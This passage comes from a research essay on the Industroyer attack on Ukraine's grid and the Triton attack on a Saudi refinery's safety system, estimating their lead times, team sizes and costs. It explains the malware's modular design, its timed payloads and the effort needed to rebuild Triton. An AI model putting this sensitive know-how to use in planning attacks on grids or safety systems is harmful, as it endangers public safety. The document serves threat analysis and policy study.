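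The program became public in June 2017, when the security companies ESET and Dragos published analyses on the same day. ESET called it Industroyer and Dragos called it CRASHOVERRIDE. At first it was uncertain whether the program had caused the blackout. ESET thought it highly probable and Dragos said it could confirm it, but neither claimed to have worked on the response at the site, and Ukrenergo had not said whether it had found the program. E-ISAC's reviewers, who included Assante and Lee, therefore rated the link no higher than "possibly true". (Lee worked for Dragos and left the scoring to the others.) Slowik (2018) gave better evidence in *Anatomy of an attack*. Logs and files from the victim's network showed the intruders copying Industroyer's components onto machines in the control network on 16 and 17 December.

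In 2015 the attackers had to work through the dispatchers' screens by hand. Industroyer sent commands directly to the substation equipment. Its launcher waited until a time the developers had set, then started a payload that switched the breakers. An hour or two later it started a second payload, which erased files and left the computer unable to restart. The attackers could therefore prepare several machines, leave, and have them all act at the same time.

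The breaker payloads came as interchangeable modules, one for each of four protocols. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between control centres and field equipment, and it works in much the same way at every site. Details specific to a substation, such as device addresses, mostly went into a separate configuration file, and some modules could find the devices automatically. An attacker could therefore reuse a module against another substation with the same protocol by supplying a new list of devices and perhaps making some adjustments. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* described the program as a framework for attacking grids in other countries as well. Anton Cherepanov of ESET, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Malware Behind Ukraine Blackout Analyzed*, said that transport, water and gas systems use the same protocols.

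Industroyer had no module for the protocol that North American grids typically rely on, so its developers would have had to write one to attack them. Its file-erasing payload looked for the files of one manufacturer's control software, the brand that Ukrenergo used. E-ISAC judged that the version analysts had recovered was specific to one target but that its developers could modify it fairly easily. Sandworm reused part of the code in 2022.

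The special effort went into the payloads, while other parts of the work were quite ordinary. Slowik found that one module seemed to draw on source code from a public toolkit, and the intruders moved through the network with standard administration tools and a freely available password stealer. He writes that their methods "would immediately be recognizable even to a junior penetration tester", someone paid to break into networks to test their security.

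Sandworm may not have needed those payloads. E-ISAC notes that intruders with the same access could probably have opened the breakers with the company's own tools, as in 2015, or with a simple script. If Sandworm only wanted an hour-long blackout, building Industroyer was a waste of time. E-ISAC's reviewers agreed with Dragos that the attack may have been a test or a demonstration, in which case Sandworm developed Industroyer with later attacks in mind. Sandworm may also have wanted to do more than cut the power.

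### The attack on the relays

A protective relay is a small computer that monitors a power line or transformer and opens a breaker when the current or voltage becomes dangerous. Along with Industroyer, the attackers brought a tool meant to make a type of Siemens relay stop responding. It relied on a flaw that Siemens had already fixed in 2015.

Analysts first treated this tool as a minor part of the attack. After reassessing the evidence, Dragos concluded that the outage was only the first step. The last step was to disable the relays, which could have led to physical destruction. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik also thinks the attackers were hoping for more widespread outages. The danger would have come when crews restored power by hand, with their computers wiped, and reconnected equipment that had no automatic protection against a fault. On this reading, Sandworm may have been counting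 partly on Ukrenergo's quick manual recovery, which made the attack look feeble.

The relay tool failed because of a trivial error that reversed the parts of each network address and sent its messages to the wrong places. Maschmeyer blames a gap in the attackers' knowledge of the target, but Slowik describes an ordinary programming mistake, a missing conversion step in the tool. Slowik's account is more trustworthy because he examined the program, and Maschmeyer relies on a later paper by Slowik for this point.

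The difference matters for lead times. If the attackers had misunderstood Ukrenergo's equipment, they would have needed more months of espionage to get it right. An afternoon of testing would probably have been enough to find a programming mistake like this one, because it would have shown up the first time anyone ran the tool against a single relay, or against any computer that recorded incoming messages. The developers had also fixed the target addresses inside the program, so nobody could correct them on the spot.

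E-ISAC's reviewers had concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers must have tested their capabilities beforehand, probably on equipment configured like the target's. Perhaps they did test the breaker modules, which worked well enough to cause an outage, but added the relay tool too late to test it. A Ukrainian official suggested to Maschmeyer that the attackers struck days before Christmas for psychological effect. If Sandworm had orders to act in December, it may have skipped the relay test to meet that date, though nobody outside the GRU knows. It is also uncertain how much a working relay tool would have achieved, because the 2017 analyses did not establish whether the substation had relays of that type that the attackers could reach.

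Other parts of the operation were much more careful. One copy of Industroyer had a compile timestamp from before the blackout but was set to start on 20 December, three days after it, so Sandworm had planned a second round from the beginning. This copy combined two of the protocol modules, which Slowik suggests was meant to overcome a fail-safe that keeps some switches from opening while current is flowing. Whoever thought of that understood substations well, whereas the relay tool looks like the work of somebody else, or of the same people in a hurry.

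### When Sandworm got into Ukrenergo

Maschmeyer counts 31 months from the emails of May 2014, but those emails went to the distribution companies. Ukrenergo was a different company with its own network, so to find out how long the attack on it took, we need to know when the hackers entered that network.

The first analyses, by ESET and Dragos in 2017, studied the payload and did not help date the break-in. E-ISAC observed that dating it would have required records from the victim, and could only cite conference talks by researchers who had seen a wave of malicious emails to Ukrainian organisations start in July 2016. Slowik used the victim's records to narrow the range. He thinks the intruders may have got in through an email campaign as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout, and he is confident that they were established in the office network by October. The U.S. Department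 of Justice puts the compromise in about April.

| Blackout | Counting from | Approximate time to the blackout | Source for the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 May 2014: first emails to the energy companies | 19 months | Maschmeyer |
| 2015 | Late spring 2015: emails that gave access to the three victims | 7 months | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 2016 | 12 May 2014: the emails to the 2015 victims | 31 months | Maschmeyer |
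| 2016 | January 2016: earliest possible emails to Ukrenergo | 11 months | Slowik |
| 2016 | April 2016: compromise of Ukrenergo's network | 8 months | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 2016 | October 2016: latest possible date of entry | 2 months | Slowik |
| 2016 | 1 December 2016: first recorded activity in the control network | 16 days | Slowik |

April is the best single estimate because it falls within Slowik's range and prosecutors may have had better evidence than the security companies. That date makes the intrusion time for the 2016 blackout about eight months, compared with about seven for 2015. Maschmeyer uses his figures to argue that more ambitious attacks take longer, but the gap of a year shrinks to about a month when both counts start from the prosecutors' dates for entry.

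The last row of the table shows how little time the final stage took. On 1 December the intruders created accounts for themselves on a machine connected to the control network. They did little more until the 12th, when they spent about two hours looking around and tried a single password on more than 100 machines, addressing each by name. Slowik infers that they had already surveyed the network, although the logs that would prove it are missing. The power went out on the 17th. In 2017, before these dates were public, E-ISAC said that the most profound implication of Industroyer was the shrinking time between entering a control system and causing an effect.

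Sixteen days were enough because Sandworm already had a finished weapon and, apparently, a good idea of what it would find. Some of that knowledge probably came from Ukrenergo's office network and some from the 2015 attack. Some was public, as E-ISAC found a series of YouTube videos describing a recent upgrade to the substation's controls. Ukrenergo's chief executive thought the attackers had picked the site because it was one of the company's most automated.

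None of this shows when work on Industroyer began, which would tell us most about how long it takes to build such a weapon from nothing. The Siemens flaw became public in 2015, so the developers most likely wrote the relay tool that year or later. They almost certainly needed access to Ukrenergo's network before they could put its addresses into the code. If the April date is right, that left them at most about eight months for the parts specific to this target. The protocol modules could be older. Dragos calls the team behind the 2016 attack Electrum, and Slowik writes that it may previously have developed industrial tools for Sandworm. In that case, it could have been working on the modules while its colleagues were still preparing the first blackout, and the build might have taken well over a year without delaying either attack.

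The 31 months are still a useful guide to how long a state without Sandworm's experience might need. They are a fair estimate of how long one well-funded group took to go from first emailing Ukrainian power companies to having an automated weapon against the grid, learning from a successful attack along the way. They are little help in predicting how soon that group could strike again.

### The officers in the indictment

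The U.S. Department of Justice charged six officers of Unit 74455 in October 2020: Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov, Anatoliy Kovalev, Artem Ochichenko and Petr Pliskin. The indictment's paragraphs on the two blackouts refer only to "the Conspirators", so they don't show how many people built Industroyer. Prosecutors link the six men by name to other operations, mainly NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, and the hacking of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

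| Officer | Role alleged in the indictment |
|---|---|
| Andrienko | Developed parts of NotPetya and of the program used against the Olympics |
| Detistov | Developed parts of NotPetya; prepared infrastructure for malicious emails to Olympic targets |
| Frolov | Developed parts of NotPetya and the program used against Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury |
| Kovalev | Wrote and sent malicious emails to many targets |
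| Ochichenko | Researched Olympic targets; wrote and sent malicious emails |
| Pliskin | Led a development team; developed parts of NotPetya and of the program used against the Olympics |

Frolov has the closest link to the blackouts. He allegedly worked on an updated KillDisk for the attack on the finance ministry. It was very similar to the version that had erased the power companies' computers in 2015, although prosecutors do not claim that he wrote that earlier version. Pliskin led a development team until June 2018, so he may well have known about Industroyer, but the indictment does not connect him with it. The indictment covers events from November 2015 onward, after most of the preparation for the first blackout.

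Four of the six men named in the indictment wrote destructive software, while Kovalev and Ochichenko specialised in the emails that got the unit into its victims' networks. None of their roles involved electrical engineering. Industroyer's developers understood substations and their protocols, so someone in or around the unit must have had that expertise. The people who matter most for estimating the labour behind a bespoke attack are therefore probably missing from the indictment. Six can't even be used as a minimum for the size of Industroyer's team, because possibly none of these men worked on it.

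According to the indictment, the unit also attacked other targets during the months it spent inside Ukrenergo. In October 2016 it broke into the State Treasury Service with a malicious spreadsheet and moved from there into the finance ministry. On 6 December, as Ukraine was preparing its year-end pension payments, it wiped computers at both and stopped about 150,000 electronic transactions. This attack took roughly two months from the first email to the damage, a quarter of the time the unit was inside Ukrenergo, and required no knowledge of breakers or relays. The intruders made their first recorded move in Ukrenergo's control network on 1 December, and the lull that Slowik noticed in the company's logs, between then and 12 December, includes the day of the treasury attack. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if some of the same people were working on both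 attacks.

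## Triton, 2014 to 2017

Sandworm's attempt to disable the relays at a Ukrainian substation in December 2016 failed because of a programming mistake. About six months later, a different group of Russian hackers was tampering with the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Their program, usually called Triton but also Trisis or HatMan, shut down part of the plant in June 2017 and again in August. The August shutdown led investigators to the program.

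Triton took from three months to more than three years to build, depending on the starting date. The longest figure is wrong because it measures the age of the hacking group rather than the time spent building the weapon. The two best sources also differ by almost a year on when the hackers got into the plant, and the weapon was probably unfinished when investigators found it.

### Why attack a safety system

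The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh came from Schneider Electric's Triconex line. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, some of them monitored burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas.

An attacker who controls such a device can make it shut down a plant needlessly, or prevent it from shutting down a plant that has become dangerous. A post for the SANS Institute argues that the hackers probably wanted to prevent a safe shutdown, because halting production would have been easier through the ordinary process controls. FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh hired to investigate, reasoned similarly in its first report, which Tripwire summarised. The hackers already had access to the ordinary controls and could have shut the plant down from there,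 but they went on to the safety system.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, called remote control of a safety system "a nearly unprecedented feat" in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019). Stuxnet 0.5 had used the protection system at Natanz to attack the centrifuges, but that system mainly protected equipment, while Triconex controllers also protect the people nearby. SecurityWeek reported that Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people". His company's earlier *TRISIS Malware* (2017) was more cautious, saying that Triton could lead to deaths but "not easily nor likely directly".

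### What the hackers had to learn

Engineers program Triconex controllers from a dedicated workstation, using a communications protocol that Schneider has not published. The hackers therefore had to work out the protocol themselves, as the security firm Midnight Blue explained in January 2018. CISA thought someone could do this with documentation for related products and a working system to observe. The hackers also had to understand the controller's processor and its firmware, the software built into the device. In CISA's tests, the malware worked on only one processor model and a narrow range of firmware versions.

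Early analysts underestimated this part of the work. Dragos and Midnight Blue both reported that Triton did not rely on any unknown flaw in the product, but neither had all of the malware's files. E&E News, drawing on interviews and non-public documents, reported that Schneider's investigators later found that Triton did exploit a previously unknown flaw in the controller. Finding such a flaw requires separate research on the device, and how long that takes is hard to predict.

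The hackers needed a Triconex controller of the right model and a copy of Schneider's workstation software to do all this. Both are far easier to get than the centrifuges and uranium gas that Stuxnet's developers probably used in tests.

The hackers learned nothing about the plant itself from any of this. Dragos points out that engineers design each safety system around the hazards of one process. Somebody who had mastered the Triconex could get into the safety controllers of any plant with the same version, but wouldn't know which changes would be dangerous there.

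### The age of the group and the length of the operation

The 2014 date comes from *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019), a FireEye report on the tools the group used to break into networks. The group compiled one of its backdoors in 2014 and uploaded it to a malware-testing service. In October 2014 it compiled a program for stealing passwords. Other backdoors were scheduled to run daily from 28 April 2014, but Miller and colleagues say that date is unrelated to the timeline of the intrusion.

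These are tools for getting into ordinary Windows networks and moving around in them. They show that the group had about three years of practice before it used Triton, but not that it spent those years working on Petro Rabigh or Triconex controllers. Dating the start of the operation to 2014 would be like dating the start of the 2015 blackout operation to Sandworm's first use of BlackEnergy.

Sources disagree about when the hackers broke in. Miller and colleagues write that they were in the target's networks "for almost a year" before they reached the safety workstation. They must have reached it by June 2017, when Triton first tripped the plant, so they would have broken in around the middle of 2016. But according to Dark Reading, US prosecutors allege that a Russian programmer first gained access to the company's office network in May 2017.

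FireEye's figure of nearly a year most likely refers to Petro Rabigh, although the two sources may differ because they describe different victims. FireEye's report drew on several investigations, including one at a second, unnamed facility, and does not always make clear which one it is describing. SecurityWeek attributed the figure only to "one attack", while Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active, researchers warn* seems to treat FireEye's account of how the hackers deployed Triton as a description of the second facility. But FireEye's report does not say that Triton was found there, and the passage containing the figure leads directly to the hackers' attempts to install Triton.

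Both dates may also be right. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did, so their account could start in May 2017 even if a colleague had broken in the year before.

The amount of work involved also suggests an earlier start. Triton was tailored to the controller model and firmware version at Petro Rabigh. The June shutdown happened during Ramadan, which ended on the 24th, so if the hackers first got in at the beginning of May, they had at most eight weeks to identify the controllers, work out an unpublished protocol, find an unknown flaw and write the program. That is very little time for a team starting from nothing. Either they had been inside since 2016, or they arrived in May with most of the work on Triconex controllers already done. An intrusion of about a year seems moderately more likely than one of three months. Triton almost certainly took more than three months to build.

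Compile timestamps do not show when the work began. *TRITON* (Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano, 2018), a paper from the security company Nozomi Networks, lists the dates of the four files that handle communication with the controllers. All four date from 3 and 4 August 2017, and the shutdown came on the evening of the 4th. The group was willing to falsify the dates of files on its victims' machines, but these dates are probably genuine because they fit the known events so well. They suggest that the developers were still changing the program within a day of its failure.

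| Counting from | Time to the shutdown of 4 August 2017 | What it measures | Source for the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2014: start date set in the group's backdoors | 39 months | Age of the group | Miller and colleagues |
| Around mid-2016: entry, inferred from "almost a year" | About 13 months | Intrusion time, longer estimate | Miller and colleagues |
| May 2017: entry as alleged by prosecutors | 2–3 months | Intrusion time, shorter estimate | Dark Reading |
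| June 2017: first shutdown | 6–9 weeks | Revision of the program | E&E News |
| 4 August 2017: latest known build | Less than a day | Last change to the program | Di Pinto and colleagues |

### Two accidental shutdowns

A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. The design is meant to catch failing hardware, but it also made the controllers hard to tamper with unnoticed.

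The hackers installed an early version of Triton in June, and within minutes the safety system shut down part of the plant, according to Dark Reading's account of the indictment. Petro Rabigh called in Schneider's specialists, who ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Several weeks later the hackers tried again with a revised version, which ran for hours and spread to other controllers before the safety system detected a problem.

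The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend. Miller and colleagues say that the hackers worked on the controllers outside normal hours so that fewer staff would be there to react to alarms. The operators saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time engineers looked further and noticed suspicious network traffic. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned more than a third of Petro Rabigh, then found Triton. E&E News reports that at least six controllers were infected and that the plant stayed down for more than a week.

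All the investigators seem to agree that the hackers did not mean to cause the August shutdown. FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant concluded this with "moderate confidence" in December 2017 (The Washington Times, 2017). The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) later blamed the shutdown on bugs in the malware. According to Midnight Blue, the reported cause was a failed check between the three processors.

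More testing might have caught this. When CISA tested the malware, at least one processor faulted whenever the program had to repeat one step of the installation. CISA does not say that this fault shut down Petro Rabigh, but this kind of problem shows up in bench tests on a single controller. The hackers probably had such a controller, since working out the protocol without one would have been very hard. Perhaps they tested only installations that went smoothly, or their controller was not running a program similar to the plant's safety program.

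The attackers' behaviour after June also suggests haste. They knew that their program had tripped the plant and had at least six weeks to find out why, but the revised version failed too. They were in effect testing on the plant itself, which Assante and Lee would expect only from attackers with a very low opinion of the operators. They went undetected in June because Schneider's specialists took the shutdown for a malfunction. The failure in August exposed Triton, and the group lost a year of work. Copies of the program became public within months, and according to the FBI, Schneider released a version of the controller in June 2018 that fixed the flaw.

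### The institute and the one named suspect

In October 2018, well before prosecutors named anybody, FireEye linked the Triton hackers to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow, according to E&E News. Someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton, and one of the group's tools contained an unusual nickname that FireEye connected with a person there.

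FireEye had "high confidence" that TsNIIKhM was involved in the intrusion, but was much less sure who had written the malware. It said it had no specific evidence that the institute did or did not develop Triton. It inferred that the institute had the expertise to do so, because some of its departments worked on critical infrastructure and military technology. In a separate analysis for customers, FireEye said that entire teams within the institute "were possibly involved".

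The US indictment dates from June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed it in March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the allegations, which no court has tested. The only defendant is Evgeny Gladkikh, then 36, a programmer at TsNIIKhM's Applied Developments Center. The centre had publicly described its work as research into computer threats to critical infrastructure, in other words as defensive. Prosecutors accuse Gladkikh and unnamed co-conspirators of installing Triton.

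The charges name only Gladkikh and don't give the size of Triton's team, so any figure would be a guess. Unlike the six GRU officers charged over Sandworm's attacks, Gladkikh worked at a scientific institute, where engineers who understood industrial equipment may have been in the same building. Such an institute could assemble a team of hackers and engineers more quickly than a unit made up only of hackers.

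The hackers also planned ahead. After the August shutdown, they broke into a file server at Petro Rabigh to find out how the company had responded, presumably to make recovery harder next time, according to Dark Reading. Prosecutors say that between February and July 2018 the hackers researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them.

### The missing half

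If a safety system stops working while the plant is running normally, nothing happens until something else pushes the process into a dangerous state. Even then, Midnight Blue notes, a plant may have other defences, such as parts designed to break first, blast protection, alarms and emergency procedures.

The version of Triton that investigators recovered was only a backdoor, which let the hackers secretly read and change the controllers' memory. Through it, they could later send instructions for what the safety system should do or fail to do. Nobody has published such instructions. Midnight Blue says the investigation found none, apparently because the hackers were still preparing the backdoor when they were discovered. Nobody has published a program for manipulating the process itself, either. The SANS Institute post calls Triton a "supporting attack" and raises the question of where the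 other attack is, the one that would have driven the plant into danger through the ordinary controls.

The hackers may also have written a second program to attack the plant's process. They could have kept it in Moscow until the safety controllers were ready, in which case it would have left no trace at Petro Rabigh. But to write it they would have needed to understand the process, and there is little sign that they were trying to. Miller and colleagues report that they had a foothold in the plant's ordinary control system and did not use it to study operations, copy sensitive information or interfere with the process. The indictment does allege some research. Dark Reading describes the hackers collecting log files about the safety system and looking through historical data on the plant's servers. This research seems to have been mostly about the Triconex controllers, although such data can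 also show how a process normally behaves.

Dragos doubts that hackers could learn enough for a destructive attack from network espionage alone. If Dragos is right, they would also have needed an insider or an engineer who knew the plant, as Stuxnet's developers probably did.

Two possible explanations of the operation don't require a twin. The SANS post mentions that hackers could disable the safety system and wait for the process to drift out of its safe range. This would save them most of the work on the process, but they couldn't choose the day. The post also suggests that Petro Rabigh may have been just a place to develop and test Triton. Some observers quoted by E&E News thought so too, partly because Russia was on good terms with Saudi Arabia in 2017 and had no obvious reason to blow up one of its refineries. A test site would explain why the hackers ignored the process, why they accepted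 the risk of a shutdown in June, and why they were looking at American refineries by the following February.

In about 13 months, the hackers got in, reached the safety system and nearly got a backdoor to work. Whichever explanation is right, a weapon that could destroy a plant would still have needed instructions for the safety controllers and, unless the hackers were content to wait for an accident, an attack on the process. Dragos considers adapting the logic to a particular site one of the most demanding parts of using Triton. A complete weapon would probably have taken well over a year, unless somebody had been working on the missing parts all along.

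The same evidence is more encouraging for a government that only wants to stop a facility for a while. The hackers halted part of Petro Rabigh for a week by accident, with an unfinished program. Dragos considers a deliberate shutdown the easiest effect to achieve by tampering with a safety system, partly because operators who no longer trust their safety equipment will keep the plant offline while they investigate.

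### Rebuilding Triton

Two groups of researchers who analyzed Triton disagreed about how much effort went into it. Midnight Blue published its analysis about a month after FireEye's announcement, using copies of the malware that had become public. It concluded that someone with enough knowledge and money could reuse Triton against another plant with Triconex controllers. It said this would be "somewhat" easier than starting from nothing because the attacker would not have to work out the protocol, but they would still have to study the new plant from scratch.

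Di Pinto and colleagues at Nozomi rebuilt the attack on real equipment. They bought a controller of the affected type and put the budget for such equipment at $5,000 to $10,000. They analysed the workstation software, worked out the protocol in detail, and wrote and ran the sort of final instructions that were missing from the recovered malware. They judged that the skills and money needed to create Triton were "not that high" and that creating it did not require a state.

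Schneider's director of cybersecurity, Andrew Kling, had said the opposite in early 2018, describing attackers with "unlimited resources", according to E&E News. Both companies had a commercial interest in their version. Schneider made the controllers that the hackers broke into, so it looked better if the attackers were exceptional. Nozomi sells protection against industrial attacks, and demand for it is higher if such attacks are easy.

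Nozomi's estimate also covers only the work on the controller, not getting into a refinery's network and staying hidden there, perhaps for a year. Even on the controller, the researchers had a large advantage, because they began by decompiling the hackers' program, which described the protocol and how to use it. They also knew from the start that the attack was possible. Their final instructions only had to work on a controller on a bench, while the hackers' had to run unnoticed in a working plant. But the researchers also did some work that the hackers seem to have skipped, such as decoding the files that describe Triconex hardware, and they built two tools for defenders.

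Their paper does not say how long the project took, but the dates limit it to less than eight months. FireEye announced Triton on 14 December 2017, and the paper appeared at the Black Hat conference the following August. If the three authors had worked on nothing else, they would have spent at most 24 person-months, plus any help from colleagues. The true figure is probably much lower. So a small team with the malware in hand could understand the controller and make it run hostile code in well under a year. The original developers must have needed more time or more people for the same steps, but the reconstruction can't show how much more, because it leaves out their dead ends, the search for the flaw, and the weeks they spent on a version that failed.

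Nozomi's experience is a better guide to how long a second attacker would need, because anyone copying Triton after 2017 could start from the same files. But CISA says an attack on newer Triconex controllers would need a different version of the malware, because those controllers have a different type of processor. The files would therefore help mainly against plants that kept the old controllers without the 2018 fix, and the FBI warned in 2022 that some unfixed controllers were still in use.

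## Why the early attacks took so long and how many people they needed

Measured from the best available starting dates, the first Ukrainian blackout took about seven months, the second about eight, Triton about a year and Stuxnet about two years. These periods start from different kinds of event, but none of the attacks was quick. If the attackers needed all that time, the next attacker will probably need it too, but if they were just in no rush, a state with a deadline could move much faster.

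### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's 2021 article gives the fullest explanation from before 2022, and it starts from what hacking has in common with spying. A hacker, like a spy in a ministry, gets results by secretly misusing something that belongs to the victim. This is cheaper than bombing and less likely to start a war, but it only works while the victim doesn't notice. A victim who finds intruders in a network can delete their programs, fix the flaw they used and change the passwords.

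So the attackers have to find a weakness in a system somebody else designed, exploit it without raising an alarm, take control of the system, and keep control until they have done the damage. Maschmeyer argues that this limits them in three ways:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. It suffers because the attackers have to learn how the system works. Hackers can be worse off than spies here, since a spy who gets stuck can blackmail someone or force a door, but nobody can force a computer to ignore its programming.
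- Intensity combines how badly an attack hurts each target with how many targets it hits. The victim's computers can only damage what they control. Doing more damage usually means getting into more of them, and each one is another chance of discovery.
- Control covers both the victim's system and the consequences of the attack. Hackers only know the parts of a system they have explored, and the rest may react in ways they didn't expect. In 1988 the Morris Worm, a supposedly harmless program for mapping the early internet, disrupted much of it by accident.

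Improving speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the other two. Attackers in a hurry do less reconnaissance and make more mistakes, and more ambitious attackers need either more time or more luck. Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because at most two of the three can be high at once. On this account, Stuxnet's makers needed years of work to achieve both intensity and control. Maschmeyer put the figure at five years in 2021, but *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (Maschmeyer 2022) gives "two to five", and the lower figure matches the programme time of version 0.5.

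This is a persuasive explanation of why industrial attacks take time, but it doesn't establish how much time. Maschmeyer turns to cases for that.

### Five Russian operations

He compares five operations against Ukraine. A front for the GRU carried out the first, and Sandworm carried out the other four. Only the two that caused blackouts were attacks on industrial systems.

| Operation | Maschmeyer's time | What happened |
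|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 3 months | Hackers disabled its computers four days before a presidential vote; staff restored them in time |
| First blackout, December 2015 | 19 months | Power returned within six hours |
| Second blackout, December 2016 | 31 months | Power returned within 75 minutes; the attack on the relays failed |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine; victims in 65 countries |
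| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Data encrypted at about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

The attacks appear to fit the pattern at first. The election attack was quick and failed. The blackouts were slow, and the second could have done lasting damage. NotPetya was quick and cut Ukraine's GDP by about half a percent, but Sandworm lost control of it. It hit Russia's own state oil company, and the United States responded with sanctions. BadRabbit used largely the same code with more restraint, but it took twice as long and achieved almost nothing.

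Maschmeyer argues that if hackers could escape the trade-off anywhere, it would be in Ukraine. Russia is a leading cyber power, the two countries are close in language and culture, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants ran on Russian technology. This is a reasonable argument for expecting other attackers to face similar limits. But the five cases are not independent tests, because they all come from one conflict and Sandworm carried out four of them. Sandworm learned as it went and reused its tools, so the time each operation took depended on the ones before it.

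The times also depend heavily on which start dates we use. On the prosecutors' dates, the blackouts took hardly longer than NotPetya. BadRabbit's time is even less certain. Maschmeyer counts it from around September 2016, three months before he starts counting NotPetya's, yet he describes BadRabbit's restraint as an attempt to correct NotPetya's mistakes. Sandworm can't have learned from those mistakes before the NotPetya attack on 27 June 2017, so the corrections took less than four months. If we use these dates, most of the relationship between time and ambition disappears.

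His measure of control has a further problem. An operation scores badly if it fails or if the victim recovers quickly, so almost any fast attack that fails will seem to confirm his argument. For instance, the programming error in the 2016 relay tool is weak evidence that the attackers needed more months.

Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction about raising speed alone, which matters most to a state in a hurry. The election attack comes closest, because Ukraine announced the vote unexpectedly in March 2014 and the hackers had about two months. They disabled the commission's computers for between a few hours and 20 hours, but they had overlooked its backups.

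The five cases support a weaker rule than the one Maschmeyer proposes. Rushing probably makes failure more likely, and attacks on a particular physical process probably take longer than attacks on ordinary computers. We can't work out from these cases how much reliability an attacker gains from a given number of extra months.

### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, agrees that the trade-off exists but doubts that it is specific to subversion (*Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's “Subversion Trilemma”*, 2022), since the bomber commanders of the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. If he is right, finding the trade-off in a cyberattack doesn't prove much about cyberattacks.

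He treats secrecy as a fourth variable that attackers can adjust, which is his most useful point for lead times. Stuxnet's makers wanted a lot of secrecy, and this slowed them down. The Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 email servers in the Hafnium campaign cared little about being noticed and moved fast. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a similar view from Langner, who estimated that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Langner also expected that later attackers might not bother with disguise, and might even want the credit.

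A state that didn't mind the victim recognising the sabotage afterwards could presumably avoid much of that work. It would still have to stay hidden until the attack, so it couldn't skip the months of careful intrusion.

Healey also thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks that hit thousands of victims at once, such as the SolarWinds intrusion, which gave Russian intelligence access to 18,000 organisations. These attacks are efficient because nearly all computers share the same weaknesses, so the attacker needs to know very little about any one of them. Shared weaknesses help an attacker get into a plant's office network, but the payload of a bespoke attack still requires detailed knowledge of one plant.

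Healey's other objections are about strategic value: many small attacks may add up, new technology may favour attackers, and states may have been holding back. Maschmeyer had partly answered the first and third in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, published two days earlier. He argued that if the earlier operations had added up to much, Russia would not have needed to invade, and that the invasion had removed most reasons for restraint without making Russian cyberattacks much more effective. It was early to judge the effect of removing restraint, since the full-scale war was less than five months old. Healey reports that Maschmeyer told him a forthcoming book would cover cumulative effects.

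### Were the attackers in a hurry?

Maschmeyer considers two rival explanations for how little the five operations achieved. Russia may have been sending signals, or it may have been testing its weapons. He rejects testing partly because Sandworm had not used the 2016 tools again, which was no longer true once it reused them in 2022. He doesn't consider that the operations may have been slow because nobody was pressing the hackers to finish.

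There is some evidence for this. The election attack, which had a fixed and unexpected deadline, was the fastest of the five. The first version of Stuxnet may have gone unused for more than a year after it was finished. Sandworm had time to attack the treasury and the finance ministry while it was inside Ukrenergo.

Both explanations could be true, since an attack may need a minimum time to be reliable and still have slack on top of it. To separate them, investigators would need to know when each payload was finished, because any time it then sat unused was slack. Complete intrusion logs would also help, because long gaps in activity suggest that the hackers had other things to do, although they may have been lying low. The best evidence would be similar attacks by the same group with and without a deadline. The rushed attacks should fail more often or have less effect if Maschmeyer is right,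 and work about as well if the group had merely been taking its time.

The election attack fits Maschmeyer's prediction, but it is one case, and the attackers might have found the backups with a few more days of reconnaissance. Judging by the whole record, I think a substantial part of the published times was slack, particularly for Stuxnet. An experienced group in a hurry could probably work faster, but with a lower chance of success.

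### What Stuxnet cost

Public estimates of Stuxnet's cost differ by a factor of a hundred. Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011) gives Langner's early guess of about $10 million. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* repeats a Dutch press claim of $1 billion. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, calls that claim eyebrow-raising and says it was almost a throwaway remark.

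Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University made the most careful estimate of what each side spent in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She concluded that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that Iran spent only tens of millions on defence, though she gives both as order-of-magnitude figures. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she explains that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are also part of the cost. She asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's cyber defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in takes, but he said that they didn't collect such data and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source anyway.

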